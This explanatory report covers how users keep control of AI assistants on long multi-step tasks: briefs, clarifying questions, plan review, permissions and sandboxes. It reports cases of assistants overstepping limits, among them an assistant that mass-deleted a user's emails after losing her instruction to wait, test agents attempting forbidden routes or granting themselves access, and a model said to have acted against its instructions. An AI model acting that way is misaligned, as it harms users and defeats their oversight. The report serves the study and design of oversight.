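# Keeping people in control of AI assistants on long, multi-step projects

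## What control means when an assistant works for a long time

An AI assistant is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task for a user. It can run code, browse the web, edit files and send messages. Many technical sources call it an agent. Unlike a chat program, which waits for the next question after each answer, an assistant may work for minutes or hours after a single request, often while the user does something else. User control is the user's ability to decide what the assistant does and to deal with the consequences. Designers of control rooms, aircraft and office software worked on the same problem decades before language models existed, and much of their thinking still applies.

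Suppose the manager of a small mail-order firm asks an assistant to clean up the customer database: merge duplicate records, correct badly formatted addresses, and email every customer whose record changes. The assistant reads the column names, writes a short program that finds likely duplicates, merges them, fixes the addresses, drafts a message and sends it to 300 people. Each action is a step, usually one use of one tool. The whole sequence is a run, which here might take perhaps 60 steps over 40 minutes. The scope is the goal the manager has authorised and the systems, data and kinds of action the assistant may use to reach it. The trace is the record of the run that she can read, including the plan, the actions, their results and the assistant's stated reasons.

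Suppose the program treats two records as duplicates when they share an email address, and some married couples share one. By the time the manager comes back from lunch, the program has merged the records of 40 couples, leaving one customer record per couple, and the assistant has written to all of them. A chat program with the same bad rule would only have given poor advice. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that a mistake in dialogue often remains only text, while the same mistake in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer.

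### Four powers

Control over an assistant on a long project means being able to do four things: set the goal and the limits, see what is happening, stop or redirect the work, and undo its effects. A user can have any one of these abilities without the others.

The manager sets the goal and the limits when she describes the job, and she might add that the billing records are off limits. But if the assistant has logged in with her password, the database will still let it change them. The assistant may misread her instruction or lose sight of it, whereas a permission is a limit that the surrounding software enforces. In their formal description of the problem, Chen and colleagues separate the user's goal, the constraints on it and the system's permissions. They also distinguish the action a model selects from the authority the system ends up exercising.

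A manager needs more than a complete record to see what is happening. The trace may list all 40 merges by record number without showing that records 2214 and 3871 belonged to a husband and wife.

A stop button halts only the assistant. If the assistant has already handed 300 messages to a mail service, the service will keep sending them. Redirecting requires more than stopping, because the manager wants to change the matching rule and keep the addresses that are now correct. Developers advertise this ability. For example, OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a model that users can steer in the middle of a run without losing progress.

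The power to undo depends on the action and weakens over time. A copy of the database can restore the merged records, but an email can't be taken back once a customer has read it. If the firm keeps its backups for a week and the first customer complains after a month, the copy is gone, and even a surviving copy would lack a month of new orders. The manager can have a perfect backup and not know that she needs it, or see each email go out in the trace and have no way to stop the rest.

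### Approving steps and supervising a process

The most literal way to keep control is to approve every action. The software pauses before each one and shows an approval prompt, where the user can allow or refuse it. A supervisor instead agrees on how the job will be done, lets it run, watches for trouble and steps in when she finds it.

In the database project, approving every step would mean about 60 prompts, and the manager would have to stay at her desk. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who had monitored assistants on everyday and office tasks. One said that anyone who has to check each step would be better off doing the work themselves. People also become less attentive when prompt after prompt turns out to be harmless, a decline called approval fatigue.

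A less obvious problem is that the prompts would show the manager the wrong thing. A request to merge record 2214 into record 3871 looks harmless, and so do the 39 that follow. The mistake is in the matching rule, which the assistant set early in the run, inside a program that she approved with one click.

Users already seem to have moved away from this level of detail, at least in programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, between October 2025 and April 2026. An automatic classifier attributed each meaningful decision in these sessions to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). A permission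 prompt before every action mostly concerns execution, which users have largely handed over to Claude.

Supervision has its own weakness, which is that the assistant keeps working when the supervisor looks away, whereas an approval prompt pauses the work until someone answers. To stay in control, the supervisor needs a record of the work that she can understand, a reliable way to stop it, and the ability to undo whatever the assistant did between the fault and the moment she noticed it.

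### How long assistants work

How closely a supervisor needs to watch an assistant depends on how long it works between user messages. Providers have begun to publish measurements of this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) draws on two datasets. The first covers interactive use of Claude Code, with a sample of 500,000 sessions for questions that required interpretation, such as how complex a task was. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) that customers' software made through Anthropic's public interface.

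The Claude Code data show whole sessions, but they come from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software. The tool calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link the calls into sessions and had to judge each action alone. Deployments that make more calls also weigh more heavily in the sample. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so Claude classified it, and their checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. All of the data come from one provider and from a few months around the start of 2026.

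Some of these doubts do not apply to the findings on duration, because they measure elapsed time across all interactive use of Claude Code and do not rely on a model's judgement. Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. A long run may take several turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic warns that turn length is an imperfect proxy for independence, since a faster model does the same work in less time.

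Newer figures from a different product show a similar median. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million US sessions with GitHub Copilot's coding assistant from the first week of June 2026. The median turn took 63 seconds, and one turn in ten took longer than about six and a half minutes. The mean was 396 seconds, slightly above the 90th percentile, because a small number of turns were very long. The published percentiles imply that the longest tenth of turns accounts for at least two-thirds of all the time, though turns that hung may inflate the mean. Whole sessions, which include the user's pauses between turns, had a median of 4.2 minutes, and a tenth of them ran for about three hours or more. The users and products differ, so the gap between the two medians, 45 and 63 seconds, is not evidence of a trend.

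A third set of numbers, easily confused with these, estimates how long a person would need to do the work users request. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026 about 81% of sampled individual users of Codex, its coding assistant, had made at least one request equivalent to more than 30 minutes of human work, and about 26% had made one equivalent to more than eight hours. The evaluation group METR expresses its time horizons in the same unit. The assistant may finish much faster than a person would. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), a model produced the estimates from a 0.1% random sample of users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their queries.

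The typical turn is therefore a minor problem for control, since anyone can watch a minute of work. The difficulty is in the rare, long turns, where one request leads to a great deal of unwatched activity. In Anthropic's June data, a single prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

### Errors over many steps

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of steps matters. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the run succeeds only when every one of its *n* steps does, then

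P(success) = *p*ⁿ.

An assistant that gets 99% of its steps right completes 10 steps without error about 90% of the time, and 100 steps about 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes 30 steps without error about 21% of the time. The chance of an error-free run falls to about half after 69 steps at 99% per step, and after about 14 at 95%. To complete 100 steps without error 90% of the time, the assistant would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

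Zhou and colleagues write that long tasks often take 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes, and that a single mistake can cascade until the user has to redo everything. The formula captures that worry, but it is a poor forecast because its assumptions rarely hold.

Errors are not independent. They are more common in hard jobs, and one mistake can cause many others, as one bad rule caused all 40 bad merges. Because errors cluster, more runs finish without any than the formula predicts. Suppose half of an assistant's jobs are easy, with a 99.9% chance of getting each step right, and half are hard, with a 98.1% chance. The average is still 99%, but about 53% of its 100-step runs succeed instead of 37%. That includes about nine in ten of the easy runs and one in seven of the hard ones. The average is therefore of little use to the manager unless she also knows which kind of job hers is.

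Assistants also fix some of their own errors, so not every error makes the run fail. If an assistant catches and fixes 80% of its mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.2%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. Something similar happened in the Copilot data, where tools failed in 9% of turns and the assistant then retried without help from the user.

It is harder to say how fully assistants repair their mistakes. In Anthropic's June report, among sessions with firm evidence of trouble, such as an error or a failed test, 60% of novices' sessions still reached at least partial success, compared with 80 to 81% for users of intermediate skill or better. By the strictest measure, which required hard evidence that the user got what they wanted, only 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts' sessions succeeded. People were directing the assistant in all of these sessions,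 so the recoveries were partly their work. Zhou and colleagues call self-correction inconsistent and say that it does not keep up as tasks become more complex, though their example models, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, are several generations old.

The errors that survive are also likely to be hard to notice. The assistant can react to a failed command because it returns an error message, but if the assistant merges the records of two different people, the database completes the merge and returns no error. The errors left after repair are therefore mostly ones that produced no message, and a manager skimming the trace is most likely to miss those too.

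The number of steps is somewhat arbitrary. Chen and colleagues point out that one shell command can replace many clicks, which makes the run shorter and each mistake larger. The formula is best used to show the general trend. A success rate that feels safe over ten steps can be inadequate over a hundred.

### The person who watches

Having a person watch for accumulating errors works badly, for reasons Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote about operators of automated process plants, with further examples from the flight deck. Automation leaves these operators with two jobs, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that it undermines both.

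She cited laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. People pay even less attention to a system that has behaved well for a long time. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The longest Claude Code turns already last more than half an hour.

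Taking over is no easier. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who steps in during an emergency doesn't have that understanding, and may also have lost the skill to run the process, because skills fade without use. Bainbridge wrote that automation can make the difficult parts of a job more difficult by taking away the easy parts. Similarly, the manager who comes back from lunch to a halted run has to reconstruct 40 minutes of the assistant's decisions before she can give a sensible order.

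The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that a plant installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. She called this an impossible task. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator, and does so faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

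The comparison with office work is imperfect, but most of the differences favour the manager. A database project can usually wait an hour, unlike an aircraft in flight. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and she closed by observing that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Her argument therefore applies most to steps that take effect at once, like the emails, and much less to steps that the manager can inspect later and reverse. The manager is worse off in one respect, because many of Bainbridge's operators had once run the plant by hand, while the manager may never have written a database query.

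### Whether to delegate at all

In the 1990s interface designers disagreed about whether software should act on a user's behalf. Shneiderman and Maes debated the question at two conferences in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997). Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, act on them quickly in small, reversible steps, and get feedback within a tenth of a second. He was most concerned about responsibility. People who understand the display and can predict what the system will do are willing to answer for the result, and he feared that software posing as an intelligent helper would weaken that willingness.

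Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, replied that people had too many things to keep track of to go on working this way, and that beyond a certain load a person has to delegate. She compared it to leaving a car with a mechanic, where the owner doesn't mind giving up control over the details, provided the job comes out more or less right. In Kasbah, one of her group's systems, users delegated by setting a goal and its limits in advance. A user who wanted to sell a second-hand CD told the software to ask $12, go no lower than $9, and finish within two months, and the software then haggled with buyers on its own. Maes accepted that users must be able to understand what an agent does and must never feel out of control, and Shneiderman said that he might have written her last slide himself.

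By the end, they largely agreed on principle but had different tasks in mind. Direct manipulation gives users all four powers with almost no extra design, because each action is small, visible and easy to undo, and the user is present for every one. When users delegate a task, they are no longer present, and most of what made those powers automatic is lost, so somebody has to design them back in.

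In 1999, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* by Horvitz proposed combining the two by having the person and the software share the initiative. His test case was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct. His twelve principles included making the automatic service easy to start and end, and preferring to do less, but correctly, when the user's intention is uncertain.

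Horvitz put the choice between acting and holding back in terms of expected utility. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, *b* the gain from acting when the user does want it, and *c* the loss from acting when the user does not. Acting is better when *p* × *b* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *c*, that is, when *p* is above the threshold

*p*\* = *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the software should act whenever it is more than 50% sure the user wants the action. If the harm is nine times as large as the good, it should be more than 90% sure before acting.

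Zhou and colleagues object that this model deals with single events, whereas the steps of a long task depend on one another and their losses add up. In the first few steps of the database project, the assistant has to guess what counts as a duplicate. About 50 later steps depend on that guess, including sending 300 emails, so the loss from a wrong guess includes all the work built on it. If that makes *c* 99 times as large as *b*, the threshold rises to 99%, and an assistant that is fairly confident should still ask. The question is also easiest for the manager to answer early on, while she is still at her desk.

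## Agreeing the task: instructions, questions and plans

The manager kept her request to clean up the customer database short because its meaning seemed obvious to her. She would never have merged a husband's record with his wife's, so she didn't think to forbid it. She could have fixed this omission before the run began by writing a fuller request, answering questions from the assistant, or reading its plan. Each takes time, and none is as dependable as she might hope.

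### What a brief contains

A brief is the user's written account of a task. A usable one covers the outcome, the limits, what counts as done, and the decisions that the user keeps. The manager's original request was only a list of activities. It left the assistant to decide what a duplicate is, and it gave nobody a way to tell whether the work had succeeded. A version she could check might look like this:

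| Part of the brief | What the manager writes |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Each customer has one record, and every postal address is in the format that the courier's software accepts. |
| Limits | Merge two records only if the full name and the postal address both match. Move past orders to the merged record, but change nothing else about them. Do not touch billing. |
| What counts as done | A spreadsheet lists every merge, with the two original records side by side. The number of records at the end equals the number at the start minus the number of merges. The courier's software accepts every address. |
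| Decisions the manager keeps | Whether to merge records that match on only one of the two fields. What the email says, who receives it and when it goes out. |

The rule about names would have kept nearly all of the 40 couples separate, since spouses rarely share a first name. The record count would not have caught the bad merges, because each removes one record just as a good merge does, and the sum still comes out right. The count is meant to catch records lost by accident, and the side-by-side list is meant to catch people merged by mistake. Since a test of completion can detect only some errors, it helps to write it with a particular error in mind.

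Even with this brief, the assistant will make some mistakes. It will leave Liz Carter and Elizabeth Carter as two customers, and it will merge a father and son who share a name and a house. The manager has accepted more missed duplicates in exchange for fewer wrong merges, because sending a customer two catalogues is a smaller problem than losing a customer's record.

A written brief is also useful later in a run, hours after the original request. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers about how they work with assistants on runs that can last from minutes to more than 19 hours. One, a neuroscientist, kept objectives and preferences for the analysis in a file called mission.md and told the assistant to consult it at every review. Another built a system for checking each task against the specification it came from. These habits come from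 experienced users, and the interviews did not measure how much they help.

### Compass and railway tracks

People who use long-running AI assistants a lot tend to write longer project descriptions for them than for a colleague. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 engineers, researchers and designers to pick a project that would take a few months and describe it twice, once for a new human colleague and once for a capable AI system. Participants had 20 minutes for each description, and the researchers varied the order. The descriptions averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague.

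The content differed too. Participants told the colleague why the project mattered and where it should end up, and suggested some open questions to explore. For the AI system, all 16 prescribed the outputs in detail, and one asked for a score from 0 to 100 for the novelty of a research idea. Half listed the sources it should use, and nine wrote rules for when it had to stop and check in. One designer assumed that it would otherwise "steamroll right ahead". An engineer worried that an AI system told only to use a database would choose a sophisticated one that was miserable to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple.

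All the participants worked at the researchers' own institution, and nobody ran the specifications. The study is therefore good evidence of what experienced users believe about assistants, but it cannot show that longer and stricter briefs get better results, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. A manager trying to be precise might have written "treat records with the same email address as duplicates", and her own instructions would then have caused the same 40 bad merges. It is safer to be strict about the outcome and the limits, and to prescribe the method only where she knows it matters.

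The participants also wanted to stop laying tracks and have a system that examines the goal, points out ambiguities and challenges an unclear request before it starts work. Petridis and colleagues observe that this conflicts with current models, which developers have tuned to follow instructions and which users expect to start at once. They suggest that an assistant should first produce a rough draft of the result, or do a quick test run of the whole job, so that users can discover what they forgot to specify. In the database project, a trial merge of ten pairs could have shown the manager a pair that was a married couple while she was still at her desk.

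### When to ask and when to assume

Horvitz's threshold compares acting with holding back. An assistant can also ask, which costs the user some attention and perhaps some delay. Let *q* be the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, and *k* the cost of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is better when *q* × *L* is greater than *k*, that is, when

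*q* > *k* / *L*.

Suppose the manager takes 2 minutes to answer a question, and a wrong rule for duplicates would leave her with 3 hours of repairs and apologies. The threshold is 2/180, or about 1.1%, so the assistant should ask unless it is almost 99% sure of the rule. A wrong guess about the date format in a spreadsheet might take her 4 minutes to fix. The threshold is then 50%, so an assistant that is fairly confident should pick a format, mention it and carry on.

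Once she has gone to lunch, a question also holds up the run. If she counts the delay as equivalent to 10 minutes of her time, *k* rises from 2 minutes to 12, and the threshold for the duplicate rule rises from 1.1% to 6.7%. It is no longer worth asking about the date format at all. This is a good reason to ask questions together at the start. Later, the assistant can reduce the delay by working on other parts of the job while it waits for an answer.

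The formula also assumes that the user knows the answer. If the manager can answer only half of such questions, each one is worth half as much, and the threshold doubles. An assistant should therefore look up what it can in the files and ask only about things the user alone can settle.

*Act or Clarify?* (2026) models people's own clarifying questions in much the same way. In its model, people weigh the burden of asking against expected regret, which is the average gap between what they get by acting now and what they could have got had they known the answer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler method. Before each action, the assistant scores its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, and it must ask if the score reaches a set threshold. A score of 0.5 means the request leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has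 a preference. This method is easy to build into a prompt, but it deals only with *q*, so it applies the same threshold to the date format and the duplicate rule, although a mistake about the duplicate rule does 45 times as much harm.

### Whether assistants notice what is missing

An assistant that doesn't notice a gap in its instructions behaves as though *q* were zero. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens in programming. It used 500 real reports of bugs and missing features from 12 Python projects. Each report came with tests that check whether a fix works. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote every report as a summary that described the general problem but left out the details needed to solve it.

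Six models attempted the tasks under three conditions: with the full report, with the summary alone, or with the summary and the chance to question a simulated user. GPT-4o played this user and answered only from the full report.

When the prompt required the models to ask questions, all six solved significantly more tasks than they did with the summary alone. The largest improvement was 74%. No model matched its success rate with full reports. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of that rate, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%.

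Without such a prompt, the models almost never asked questions. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave the models complete or incomplete reports and let them choose whether to ask questions. One prompt neutrally invited questions if anything was unclear. Another strongly encouraged questions, telling the model that its success depended on having all the relevant details. The table shows how often each model failed to ask about an incomplete report and how often it asked needlessly about a complete one.

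| Model | Failed to ask, neutral prompt | Asked needlessly, neutral prompt | Failed to ask, strong prompt | Asked needlessly, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

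Encouraging models to ask questions worked well for Claude Sonnet 4, but it made Llama ask about nearly every report, complete or not, and made Deepseek ask less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it performs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on complete reports. Evidently, a model can be good at a task and still fail to notice when information is missing. A user who adds "ask me if anything is unclear" to a brief should test it on a deliberately incomplete request before relying on it.

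The models also differed in what they asked. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about what they could not find there, using about four questions per task. Qwen asked about six when the prompt forced it to, and got only slightly more information. Deepseek often asked about implementation details that the user did not know. In the manager's database, the assistant can find out for itself that 40 pairs of records have the same email address and different first names, but it has to ask her whether she regards each pair as one customer. If it reports the 40 pairs when it asks, she can answer in seconds, and she learns about a problem she had not thought of.

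These experiments are somewhat artificial. GPT-4o's summaries leave out more than most vague reports by real people, and a simulated user is more patient than a busy person. The researchers looked for questions only in the first three turns, so they counted a model that noticed a gap later as having missed it. Some models may also have seen the original reports in training and filled the gaps from memory, which would make questions look less useful than they would be on a private project the models had never seen. All six models date from 2024 or 2025.

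Results with a newer model suggest that the design of the software matters as well as the model. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an underspecified version of the same set of tasks. A single agent that both wrote the code and decided whether to ask questions solved 61.2% of the tasks. A system that separated detecting missing information from coding solved 69.4%, and it asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones. One possible explanation is that a model in the middle of solving a problem tends to keep solving it, which a model used only to look for gaps would not do.

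Guessing does more harm outside a test environment. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) covers 69 families of server administration tasks, all based on real incidents. The study varied how clearly an instruction stated its intent, how precisely it identified the target, and how far the damage could spread, while keeping the safe action the same. Across five set-ups using Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, incomplete instructions led assistants to overstep in systematic ways. When the target was vague, they tended to act on the wrong one. Cues about how far damage could spread had only a weak effect, which is worrying because assistants should be more willing to ask when more could be lost.

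### Why assistants stop in practice

Assistants do ask questions in everyday use. On the most complex tasks in Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks, and more than twice as often as people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 11% of stops were to get approval before an action.

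It is often worth asking the user to choose between approaches, since only the user may know which trade-off is acceptable. It is also appropriate that Claude asked more questions as tasks became more complex. But Anthropic counted only the questions Claude asked and had no count of those it should have asked. When an assistant guesses without asking, there is no stop to record, so the fatal decision about shared email addresses in the database project would not appear in these figures.

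Complex tasks also contain more decisions, so an assistant can ask more questions and still guess at a larger share of those decisions. Suppose a simple task has one choice that the user ought to make and a complex task has ten. An assistant that asks one question in every two simple tasks and one in every complex task asks twice as often on complex tasks, but it guesses at nine in ten of the user's choices instead of half. Some of its questions may also be unnecessary. To find out whether an assistant stops at the right moments, researchers would need to know what was missing from each task, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues did, or have users review a completed run and mark the choices they would have wanted to make.

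### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down how their models should handle these decisions. Since late 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave, has limited autonomous work to a scope that the assistant and the user share in advance. Much like a brief, the scope covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects it may cause (such as spending money or sending messages), which systems and data it may use, and when it must pause. It must also set a time or condition after which the assistant stops unless someone renews the scope.

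Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, leaves more to the model's judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when something is genuinely ambiguous. The constitution treats waiting for a person during long tasks as a real drawback, so Claude should look for ways to avoid it, such as asking its question while it works on something else, or making its choices visible and easy to reverse. Claude should be most cautious just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

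OpenAI, too, wants its models to keep side effects small and to prefer steps that the user can undo. The two companies differ mainly in emphasis, with OpenAI relying more on an agreed scope and Anthropic more on the model's judgement. If the manager leaves for lunch without mentioning emails, whether OpenAI's model may send 300 messages depends on the scope she agreed to. Under Anthropic's approach, Claude should carry on with the records, draft the messages, and hold them until she is back. An explicit scope is easier for a user to inspect and for a product to enforce, but it depends on somebody having thought of emails beforehand. Judgement can cover cases that nobody foresaw if the model recognises them, but the experiments on incomplete instructions suggest that it may not always do so. Both documents describe how the models should behave, but do not report how often they do.

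### Reviewing a plan

In plan review, the assistant writes down what it intends to do and waits for approval before it changes anything, so the user does not have to rely on it to notice a gap in the instructions. The user makes one decision instead of answering dozens of approval prompts, and makes it before later steps depend on a mistake.

Programmers appear to take these reviews seriously. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is probably part of the explanation. But the gap also reflects a difference in content, because plans involve choices that users have opinions about, such as which approach to take, while most permission requests are for routine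 commands that should be approved. Users may also reject a plan because they want another revision or have thought of a better idea. Most importantly, the figures do not show whether people reject the bad plans and accept the good ones.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied this in *Plan-Then-Execute*, with poor results. They analysed data from 248 people recruited online, who used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated everyday tasks, including currency exchange, a credit card payment, an alarm and a trip to Japan. The researchers chose three tasks for which the assistant's plan was correct and three for which it was flawed. They divided the participants into four groups. One could edit the plan, one could check and correct each action as the assistant carried it out, one could do both, and one could do neither.

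For each task, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result. He et al. counted their trust as calibrated if they trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, trust was calibrated about 50% of the time in all four groups, the level expected by chance, and being able to edit the plan made no difference.

The results for individual tasks show why. People trusted plans that looked plausible, whatever their quality. In the two groups that could not edit plans, between 81% and 97% of participants trusted each correct plan, and between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed one. Being involved in planning and execution also raised participants' mental workload.

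Editing often made the plans worse. On a five-point scale, average plan quality was 3.8 without editing and 3.6 to 3.7 with it, and the decline was clearest for plans that were correct to begin with. In the alarm task, 95% and 89% of runs succeeded in the groups that used the original plan, compared with 75% and 82% in the groups that could edit it. Editing helped with the currency task, where the assistant had put two transactions into one step and would carry out only one. Nobody succeeded at that task without editing the plan, and only 10 to 13% succeeded with editing. Across all six tasks, people who could both edit the plan and correct the actions got 56% right, compared with 54% when everything was automatic, a difference that was not statistically significant.

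The manager would probably do better than these participants, who were working on other people's errands with a model that is now several generations old, and who had to remember a formatting rule from a tutorial to spot the flaw in the currency plan. She knows what she wants for her own business, much as Claude Code users do for their own software. But her knowledge helps only if the plan includes the decision it bears on. She would approve a plan that reads "find duplicates, merge them, correct addresses, email customers" because it sounds plausible, but she would object to one that reads "treat two records as duplicates if they share an email address; this affects 40 pairs, for example Anna and Peter Lindqvist". It therefore makes sense to ask the assistant to state its rules and assumptions in the plan, with a count and a real example for each.

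A correct plan does not guarantee correct work. In the trip to Japan, the assistant's plan earned full marks, but when the assistant carried it out automatically, it usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Only 6% of runs succeeded when people could change neither the plan nor the actions. The figure rose to only 23% when people could check and correct each action.

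## Limiting what the assistant may do: permissions and approvals

Approving a plan does not ensure that the assistant follows it. The manager wrote "Do not touch billing" in her brief, but nothing enforces that instruction while the assistant uses her password. If she gives the assistant its own login that cannot write to the billing tables, the database will reject any change to an invoice, even if the assistant decides to make an exception.

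### Written and enforced limits

A written limit can fail because it drops out of the assistant's memory. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who asked an assistant to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The assistant's memory system dropped the instruction to wait, and the assistant began deleting messages in bulk.

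Programmers often keep standing instructions in a text file that the assistant reads as it works. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) collected 481 such public files written for Claude Code. A model picked out 870 security rules and compared them with the product's documented controls, and two security practitioners checked a sample. Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce only about 4 to 16% of the rules, depending on how closely a control had to match the rule. Some teams may enforce other rules with their own code, which Yan did not examine. But a person writing a rule can't tell from the file or the product whether any software enforces it.

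Few rules have a matching control because permissions work on things software can recognise, such as a command, a file or a web address. Claude Code can block the command that publishes a package, but it has no built-in way to allow that command "only when cutting a release", because it can't tell whether a release is under way. Similarly, the manager's database can lock the billing tables, but a login that can edit customer records can also merge the wrong ones. To enforce her rule that the name and postal address must both match, somebody would have to write a program that checks every merge.

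Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a 278-word rules file with an enforced gate, a model-free filter placed in front of a mock online service. Three coding assistants faced situations that tempted them to break a rule, such as having a request refused when another route was marked "do not use". In 90 steps behind the gate, they attempted five forbidden requests, three without the rules file and two with it. All five came from the same assistant, and the gate blocked them all. In 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file, forbidden requests reached the service seven times.

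These numbers are small, and because of an error in the script, Dhuri never tested the rules file on these requests without the gate, so the study can't show how well the file works alone. It does show that a written rule can have side effects. The file included a rule to add a safeguard against repeated requests, which the tasks did not require, and a rule to do exactly what the task specified. Codex followed the first rule at the expense of the second, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

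Developers have the same difficulty with their own models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a long-running model had acted against its instructions, and in September it shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. A manager cannot retrain a model that oversteps, as OpenAI can. She can only reword her brief, so she has even less reason to rely on wording alone.

Written limits are still worth having. Yan cites an earlier experiment in which removing one sentence about scope raised an assistant's rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%. Written limits are also the only ones available for anything that software can't recognise. But where a mistake would be severe, the manager needs a limit that holds even if the assistant ignores it.

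### Kinds of enforced limit

A narrow credential is a login or key that covers only what the task requires. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala recommends delegating a task rather than a role. In his example, an employee called Emily asks an assistant to get her viewing access to a customer's usage dashboard. The system records the assistant, Emily's account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. This authority expires if unused. Lending the assistant an administrator's account would be quicker, but Vuppala avoids it. When Emily adds that the dashboard's owner is away and asks for immediate access, the assistant tries to grant it directly, and the application refuses. One of his team's test assistants had also tried to grant access directly, without being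 told to. The application can refuse only because it can tell the assistant from an administrator, which is a good reason never to let an assistant use a person's login.

Read-only access lets the assistant look at data without changing it. It suits the first half of the database project, when the assistant only has to find likely duplicates. But it does not keep the data confidential, because an assistant that can read every customer's address and send email could send the addresses to someone.

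A sandbox is an isolated workspace with restricted access to everything outside it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex running on a user's own computer can typically touch only the current workspace and by default cannot reach the network. A separate approval policy controls when it must stop and ask. For its own staff, OpenAI lets Codex connect to expected network destinations, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. If the manager's assistant worked on a copy of the database with no connection to the mail service, its 40 bad merges would affect only the copy. But somebody must eventually transfer the cleaned records and send the emails, which ends the isolation.

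A blocked action is one the software prevents, whatever reason the assistant gives. Blocking works best for actions that the task never needs, such as deleting backups. A list of forbidden commands covers only the ones its author thought of, and an assistant may reach the same result with a different command. A short list of permitted actions is safer, although it takes longer to write.

An approval prompt is also an enforced limit, since the assistant can't proceed until someone answers. But it leaves the decision to the user, so it protects her only if she notices what is wrong with the request.

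All these limits have drawbacks. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 89 computing tasks, first with no restrictions and then under two restrictive policies. The stricter one allowed only listed network addresses, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Under that policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible, which could account for up to 7.9 points of the loss. Much of the rest came from removing administrator rights, which an office project rarely needs. That change alone accounted for 15.3 of the 18 points that GPT-5.6 Luna lost.

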